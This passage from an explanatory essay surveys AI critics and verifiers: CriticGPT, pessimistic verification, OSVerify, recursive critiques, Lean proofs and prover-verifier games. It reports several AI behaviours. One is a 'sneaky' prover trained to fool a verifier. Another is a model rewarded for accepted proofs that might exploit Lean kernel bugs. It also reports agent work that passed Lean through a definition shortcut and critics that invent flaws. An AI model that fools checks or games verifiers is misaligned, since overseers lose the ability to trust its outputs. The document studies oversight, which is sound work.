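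In one example, a function is supposed to open only files inside the folder "/safedir". It checks only whether the file's path starts with those characters, so it would also open a file in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT's critique identified this bug, which a programmer can confirm with one test. The critique also listed as a problem that the function opens files only for reading, though the user had given no reason to think it was one.

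Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. McAleese and colleagues think they caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and secondarily because they were unfamiliar with some of the software libraries.

The models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and choosing the one with the highest total after adding a bonus for each passage it criticized to its reward-model score. A larger bonus favored longer critiques. They don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

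People who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false reports. But according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), raters sometimes made mistakes after seeing a bug that CriticGPT had invented.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When it flagged a problem, another person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second raters judged "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Even so, it shows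 that a critic can direct people to answers worth checking again.

Another experiment came closer to what raters do in RLHF. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem, without running any code. One solution passed the problem's tests and the other failed. Critiques of both solutions made no significant difference to the contractors' accuracy. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to each problem, but took only one critique of each solution, which usually missed the bug. The evidence that critics help people list flaws is therefore much better than the evidence that they help people choose the correct answer.

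### One objection or a majority?

A single critique may miss a flaw that the next one catches, so developers often run several checks and combine the verdicts. The rule for combining them matters a great deal. Suppose each pass has a 30% chance of catching the flaw in a wrong proof and a 5% chance of objecting to a correct one, and that the passes are independent. Seven passes then give these results:

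| Rule | Wrong proofs rejected (*d*) | Correct proofs rejected (*f*) | *d* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a single pass | 30% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Reject if most of seven object | 13% | under 0.1% | 0.13 |
| Reject if any of seven objects | 92% | 30% | 0.62 |

Majority voting catches fewer wrong proofs than a single pass because 70% of the passes on a wrong proof find no flaw, and these usually outvote the rest. Rejecting a proof when any pass finds a flaw avoids this problem but also rejects more correct proofs.

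*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the last rule pessimistic verification. The paper's most effective version first checks the whole proof, then concentrates on each half in turn, then on each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With three rounds, a proof gets at most seven checks, and an obviously wrong proof may need only one.

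The test used 1,000 expert-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. With GPT-5-mini as the verifier, the catch rate rose from about 66% for a single check (implied by the published scores) to 82%, while the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%. The catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, *d* − *f*, rose from about 0.58 to 0.67.

If every flaw had received just two independent checks, each with a 66% chance of catching it, 88% of the flaws would have been caught, which is more than the actual rate. Three rounds can give each part of a proof three checks, so this model must tend to miss many of the remaining flaws repeatedly, even when it concentrates on the right part of the proof.

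### When the human label is wrong

Huang and colleagues then read a number of the rejections that counted as mistakes because the human graders had given the proof full marks. They sorted the verifiers' objections into critical errors, minor errors that are easy to fix, and baseless complaints:

| Verifier | Rejections read | Baseless | Minor error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
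| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

In 9 of GPT-5's 20 cases, the proof contained a critical error that the graders had missed. Only two of its objections were baseless, compared with 18 of 20 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model. Rejecting a proof on a single objection is therefore much more reasonable with a strong verifier than with a weak one.

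Full marks mean only that the grader found no flaw, which is weaker than certifying the proof correct. If graders miss errors that a good verifier catches, the verifier's measured false rejection rate will be too high. GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of the proofs with full marks. If half of the rejected proofs were wrong, as in the 20 cases that Huang and colleagues read, its actual false rejection rate would be closer to 8%. However, the people who designed the method also classified the verifier's objections, so an independent review would be stronger evidence.

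Objections can also help a model repair its work. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when it answered directly. It scored 22 when it revised its proofs using objections from pessimistic verification, but used about eight times as many tokens. On one problem, though, its score fell from 6 to 4, and in other tests Huang and colleagues saw the model spoil correct solutions.

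### Confirming each alleged error

With pessimistic verification, one invented flaw is enough to discard a correct proof. This is a serious drawback in research, where a correct solution to a hard problem may be rare and valuable. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore set a limit on the false rejection rate and try to catch as many wrong solutions as possible within it. Their method, OSVerify, uses one model call to allege an error and separate calls to confirm it:

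1. A model splits the solution into two parts and then splits each part again, unless a part is too simple to divide.
2. For the whole solution and for every part, a proposer lists possible errors and explains how each could invalidate the solution. It always sees the full solution, so that it doesn't object to something explained elsewhere.
3. A validator examines one alleged error at a time and labels it not real, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each error.
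4. The share of "substantial" verdicts becomes that error's score.
5. The solution gets the score of its worst alleged error, or zero if the proposer found none.
6. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold, which the researchers choose to keep false rejections within the limit.

Step 4 of the method averages repeated judgments of the same alleged error, so a single mistaken verdict has little effect. Step 5 rejects the solution if it finds even one substantial error, because one is enough to refute it. The proposer can therefore make many false allegations without harming the result, as long as the validator dismisses them.

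Nie and colleagues tested whether confirming an alleged error is easier than judging a whole solution. They scored both tasks with AUROC, which measures how well a judge ranks cases. For whole solutions, it is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On attempts at research problems from First Proof, the open model gpt-oss-120B scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific alleged errors.

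This is direct evidence that confirming a flaw is easier than judging a whole answer, at least for this model. But the 0.90 applies only once the proposer has alleged an error, and the validator can't confirm a real flaw that the proposer never mentions.

The catch rates for the full method include these misses. The next table shows the share of wrong solutions rejected when the verifier may reject at most 5% of correct ones. "Voting" means that the same model judged the whole solution 16 times, and the rejection threshold was set to meet the 5% limit.

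| Model and test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120B, Hard2Verify | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-120B, First Proof | 36% | 58% | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini, Putnam competition | 58% | 83% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini, Hard2Verify | 83% | 86% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini, First Proof | 43% | 60% | not tested |

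OSVerify also beat voting when both used the same number of tokens, so the improvement doesn't come just from extra computation. Simple pessimistic voting, which checks the whole solution 16 times and rejects it if any check reports an error, nearly always exceeded the 5% limit. It stayed within the limit only with GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify.

Some of these figures are probably optimistic. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used to measure the catch rates. Hard2Verify has only 42 correct proofs, so a 5% limit on false rejections allows only two. In the Putnam set, the correct solutions are official ones and the wrong ones come from AI models, so a verifier might partly tell them apart by style. Training the validator, partly on other Putnam problems, helped most on the Putnam set. It added only about four points on First Proof and nothing on Hard2Verify.

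### Real errors in results that survived

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The papers' main conclusions all still held after revision.

The errors were therefore real, but none refuted a main result. A false step in a proof can be fixable, like a bug in a program. Whether such a paper counts as wrong depends on what the judge is asked to assess. Someone who needs a complete proof should send the paper back, but a verdict of "wrong" would mislead someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

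This ambiguity also affects training. If a judge rejects an answer for any confirmed error, training encourages the model to fix every step. If the judge rejects it only for errors that change the conclusion, a sloppy proof of a true theorem gets the same reward as a careful one. OSVerify's label for minor errors lets developers choose either rule, but the validator still has to decide how serious each error is.

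### Critics of critics

If a criticism is easier to check than an answer, a criticism of a criticism might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 university graduates in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. At the first level, a critic read two people's answers to a multiple-choice question, compared their reasoning and chose an answer. At the second level, another person read both answers and two such critiques before choosing. A third level added two second-level critiques.

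On questions from school mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 66% for people answering alone to 83% for first-level critics, 91% at the second level and 94% at the third. People took about 15 minutes at each level, so the improvement didn't come from spending longer on each judgment.

But later judges also saw more answers. A second-level critic could draw on the work of four other people, and taking the most common of five people's answers already gave 82%. Pooling answers could therefore account for about 16 points of the 24-point rise from the first answers to the second level. The remaining nine points equal about six of the 64 questions. On the four other tasks, which included reading comprehension and logical puzzles, second-level critics beat a vote of five answers by only two to five points.

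The third level, critiques of critiques, was less useful when people judged AI. Wen, Lou and colleagues chose mathematics and English questions on which two Qwen models did better than the participants. People who read the models' answers did much better than people working alone. Their accuracy on mathematics rose from 44% to 69% with the larger model, and to 70% when they also read its critiques. Adding the model's critiques of those critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of subject and model, and raised it in one. The drops were only one to three questions out of 64, so they don't show that a third level does harm, but the results give little reason to add one.

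Models that criticized their own answers in the same way also had trouble, especially when both answers they read were wrong. In that case, Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer only about 1% of the time, compared with 56% when one of the two answers was right. A chain of critics can't correct a flaw that none of them notices, and reading several wrong answers may make the flaw harder to notice.

### What a critic's silence is worth

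If a critic reports no flaw, the odds that the answer is correct increase by a factor of (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*), as with any other check. For gpt-oss-120B with OSVerify on the First Proof problems, the factor is about 2.3, which raises a 50% chance of being correct to about 69%.

Suppose researchers generate 1,000 solutions to hard problems and 20 are correct. At the same rates, OSVerify would pass 19 of the correct solutions and about 412 of the wrong ones. Voting would pass about 628 wrong ones, so OSVerify would save experts more than 200 reviews. But about 96% of the solutions OSVerify passes would still be wrong, so a pass is far from proof that a solution is correct.

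A critic may also stay silent by design. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. They found that programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so they accepted one that misses somewhat more bugs. A comment is worth making only if its expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking it plus the harm from a false alarm.

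Suppose a correct warning saves an hour, checking any warning takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A warning is then worth giving only if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. A reviewer that follows this rule would withhold five warnings that each had a 20% chance of being right, even though on average one of them would be about a real bug. The Codex reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes that Codex had written by itself. In the rest, it may have found nothing, or it may have found possible bugs that were too unlikely to be real to report.

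Trębacz and colleagues consider an over-sensitive checker acceptable for training, where catching errors matters more than avoiding false alarms. A clean review from such a checker is better evidence of correctness than one from the version programmers use. But they warn that a model trained too hard against the checker may become overly cautious, and that programmers may treat a clean review as a guarantee.

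Other critics almost always report something. storaged (2026), a project that maintains Linux storage software, had a language model review its code. The model found that the code passed the wrong number to a function that looks up error messages, so it would always report the same error. A programmer can confirm this by reading a line or two. After the developers fixed the first set of problems, another review produced new ones. By the last run, the model was finding almost no new real problems, but it was still reporting false or trivial ones. The developers had to check the reports to tell that it was finding fewer real problems.

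Even after repeated review, a different critic may find more flaws. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found a mistake in an earlier version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed it. This is a single case, but it shows that further rounds may add little when the reviewers tend to miss the same mistakes.

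A critic may also fail to report a flaw that the model has partly detected. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at answering whether a summary contained a flaw than at describing one, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. McAleese and colleagues found the reverse in some cases. They trained separate models to classify code as altered or unaltered, and in the cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Asking for both a verdict and a list of flaws may therefore reveal more than asking for only one. Neither will help the judge much with the obfuscated arguments that defeated human debaters, because a verdict that something is wrong doesn't show where the flaw is.

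A catch rate measured on planted flaws holds only for similar flaws, and CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the bugs contractors had inserted. If code may contain other kinds of error, a critique that reports no flaws is therefore weaker evidence that the code is correct than CriticGPT's catch rate on inserted bugs would suggest.

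## When can an answer be certified correct?

An answer can be certified correct when a reviewer can check everything that could be wrong with it. Otherwise, a review that finds no errors leaves doubt, because the reviewer may have overlooked something. In a finished Sudoku, each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9, and the grid must keep the digits printed in the puzzle. These are the only requirements, so a reviewer who checks all 27 groups and the printed digits and finds no errors has certified the grid.

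The same check wouldn't certify that the puzzle has only one solution, because that claim concerns every other way of filling the grid. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) uses the term "completeness blind spot" for this problem, where testing a proposed answer can confirm that it works but can't show that no other answer is missing. For example, if someone asks for every number whose square is 9 and a model answers "3", the answer passes the test because 3 squared is 9, but it leaves out −3.

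### Proving that nothing better exists

Calling a plan the best possible is also a universal claim, since it means no other plan beats it. A linear program asks for the highest or lowest value of a total, such as profit, when the total and all the limits are sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. For these problems, a few extra numbers can certify that a plan is the best possible.

Suppose a bakery has 10 hours of oven time and 16 kilos of flour. A cake takes one hour and two kilos and earns €4, while a tray of rolls takes one hour and one kilo and earns €3. A model recommends 6 cakes and 4 trays of rolls. This plan uses exactly 10 hours and 16 kilos, and earns €36. To show that no plan earns more, let *x* be the number of cakes and *y* the number of trays. Every possible plan has to satisfy two limits:

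- Oven: *x* + *y* ≤ 10
- Flour: 2*x* + *y* ≤ 16

Doubling the first limit and adding the second gives 4*x* + 3*y* ≤ 36. The left side is the profit, so no plan can earn more than €36. The multipliers, 2 for the oven and 1 for the flour, solve a second linear program called the dual. Whenever a linear program has a best solution, a theorem guarantees multipliers that prove it is the best.

The multipliers are a certificate. Finding them for a large problem may take a powerful computer, but Cook points out that a phone could then verify the solution. The multipliers also prove that no plan earns €40, which nobody could show by trying plans one at a time. But they certify the answer only for the problem as stated. If the problem omits the hour the oven needs to heat up, the bakery can't carry out the plan, even though the algebra is right.

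### Machine-checked proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs as code. A person or an AI model writes a formal statement of the theorem and then a proof, which Lean translates into a very basic language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that keeping the kernel small and separate makes the system more trustworthy, because users don't have to rely on the other software that helped produce the proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms it uses.

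The kernel can have bugs too. The release notes for version 4.32.2 of Lean (2026) describe one that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, even a false one. An independent checker had a different bug instead, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both. The developers have fixed both bugs. An honest proof is unlikely to trigger such a bug, but a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted might learn to look for one.

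A more common problem is that the formal statement doesn't match what its author meant. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives the example of the inequality that the square root of the product of any two non-negative numbers is at most their average. For 4 and 9, the root is 6 and the average is 6.5. If a model writes the formal statement only for numbers that are at least 1, Lean will accept a valid proof, but the theorem won't cover numbers such as 0.5. Similarly, Lean would accept a proof that the faulty median function is correct for every list of odd length.

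*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a statement whose conditions are impossible to meet, which is true only because it never applies to anything. It also reports that in one research project run by AI agents, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof because of a shortcut in a definition. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are far shorter.

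Certifying an answer correct takes care even with a formal proof. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all the Lean code for a theorem from theoretical computer science. The research team and an author of the original paper then audited the main statement and every definition it depended on, down to Lean's basic building blocks.

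Language models are less reliable at this comparison. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol approved no weakened statements, but recognized only 52.4% of the faithful ones. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false formal statements that an AI failed to catch in several rounds of reviewing its own work. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposing bigger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. Those failed proofs were at least a warning, whereas a statement that is true but too weak may be proved at the first attempt, with no sign that anything is wrong.

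Mickus and Petkevičius also audited ten projects in a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying very large integers. The campaign's website marked five as proved, but only three of these established the full claim. The other two covered only special cases with fixed constants.

### What Lean checked in the Navier–Stokes result

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI published a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a Lean proof, which took GPT-6 Astra another 17 hours to write and verify.

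In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that Lean has established the theorem but find that the paper and the code prove it differently. One lemma in the paper says that controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of one function is enough to control another function and its first *m* derivatives. The closest Lean theorem requires *m* + 5, so Lean checked a weaker claim. The paper and the code also use different arguments for a bound involving the fluid's pressure, and they reach different results. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean proof doesn't show the paper to be right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

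They explain that such differences arise because a model asked to turn a written proof into Lean keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, and any valid proof will do. If the original contains a mistake, the model has to replace that part to succeed. To demonstrate this, they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean's approval was therefore not evidence that the original proof was correct.

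Someone who only needs the Navier–Stokes theorem can rely on Lean. But a mathematician who borrows the lemma from the paper would be using a claim that Lean hasn't checked. The computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg made a similar distinction in *Mathematics and AI* (2026), when OpenAI released solutions to 372 mathematical problems in October. She predicted that the results would be true, but left open whether the papers contained any proofs that would help people understand them.

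### Training a model to be checkable

Most answers are in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. The larger model, the prover, played two roles, and each round of training had two stages:

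1. The researchers trained the small verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover against this verifier. In its "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it earned them for convincing wrong solutions.

The game has two goals. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write, including those designed to fool it.

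Real models only approximate these goals. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover generally needed more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers against the verifiers, and some of the larger verifiers withstood every attack after the first round. But soundness is itself a universal claim, so no number of failed attacks can certify it.

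Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's work faster and more accurately as training progressed. When the researchers instead rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors judged them less accurately.

Training the helpful prover to give checkable answers made it more accurate than the starting model, but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at about 20 percentage points, with accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

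Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by separating solving from explaining. They first trained a solver model solely to get the right answer. They then trained a translator model to rewrite the solver's work in a form a small verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer. They also redefined completeness to require only that the verifier accept the translation when the answer is correct, so the system may still get some problems wrong. During training, the translator lost reward if it made a wrong answer especially convincing.

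The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right on its own and 56.9% with the translator, which kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary game got 22.3% right. This is good evidence that a translator can preserve accuracy, but weaker evidence that separating the solver from the translator explains the ordinary model's whole shortfall. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may have held it back. They also used small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

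The translator only has to keep the final answer, so its explanation may differ from the solver's reasoning, much as OpenAI's Lean proof differs from its paper. This is harmless if the user only needs an argument they can check, but not if they want to know how the solver reached the answer.

### Deciding when enough checks have passed

A judge who can't check everything needs a rule for when to stop. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a rule that limits the chance of accepting a false claim. Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability at most *q*, whatever happened in earlier checks. The judge starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/*q* after each pass. The judge rejects the claim if it fails any check and accepts it once the evidence value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting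 a false claim.

With *q* = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the evidence has to reach 20. It starts at 1 and doubles with each pass, so five passes are enough (2, 4, 8, 16, 32). If the claim is false, each check doubles the evidence at most half the time and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. A value that starts at 1, never falls below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds even if the AI adapts its replies to the judge's earlier questions.

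The guarantee limits how many false claims are accepted. As with OSVerify, most accepted claims can still be false if very few of the claims checked were true.

The value of *q* is known for multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose an AI claims that *C* is the product of matrices *A* and *B*. The judge picks a random list *t* of zeros and ones, multiplies *t* by *B* and the result by *A*, and compares this with *C* times *t*. This takes far less work than multiplying *A* by *B*. If *C* has a single wrong entry, say in the third column, the results differ whenever the third number in *t* is 1, which happens half the time. With more errors, the chance of a difference is still at least one half. Because the judge draws a new list for each check, every wrong matrix has at least this chance of being caught each time.

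People also make mistakes when checking. If the judge does each check correctly with a probability of at least 90%, a false claim may pass each check with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, so the rule requires six passes. A true claim must also pass all six, and if every mistake leads to a rejection, it does so only about 53% of the time.

Random checks are much weaker when an error appears in only a few places. Zhang and colleagues consider an AI that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, checking one requirement at random will miss the problem 99% of the time. With a judge who is 90% reliable, accepting the claim would take 332 passed checks. Checking all 100 requirements once, without mistakes, would establish whether the claim is true.

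For open-ended answers, it is hard to justify any value of *q* below 1, because the limit must hold for every false claim and every way the AI might defend it. The schedule has such a limit because its organizer can list all the requirements in advance, but nobody can list everything that might be wrong with an essay. A catch rate from past answers can't replace this limit. It is only an average, and the next wrong answer may contain an error that the judge always misses.

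Such averages can change a lot from one set of questions to another. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without a change and 67% of the right ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones. An estimate of *q* from GPQA would therefore have been badly wrong for Humanity's Last Exam.

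### Requests without a full specification

Yin argues that a check can rule out every error only for properties that people can specify formally. For open-ended matters such as a medical diagnosis, a checker can at best compare the answer with reliable evidence. But even an answer to an open-ended request usually has some parts that a judge can certify. Suppose a couple asks whether to fix the interest rate on a mortgage of €200,000 over 25 years:

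| Part of the answer | What a judge can certify | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "At 4%, you will pay €1,056 a month." | The arithmetic | Whether the couple will get that rate |
| "The lender charges a fee for early repayment." | That the lender's document mentions the fee | Whether the document is up to date |
| "Interest rates will probably rise." | That a particular forecaster predicts this | Whether the forecast is any good |
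| "You should fix the rate." | That this follows from stated assumptions and priorities | Whether those assumptions and priorities are right |

Similarly, a judge can certify an essay's length, confirm that the works it cites exist, and compare its quotations with the originals. But whether its argument is fair or original is a matter of judgment, and two careful readers may disagree.

Certifying each part of an answer doesn't certify the whole, because the answer may leave out something important. Every sentence of the mortgage advice could be accurate, but the advice could still omit the early repayment fee, a serious problem if the couple plans to move in two years. A more specific request can make some omissions easier to detect. If the couple asks for every fee in the lender's price list, a judge can compare the answer with the list and certify that none is missing. But they have to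 know that fees matter to ask for them.
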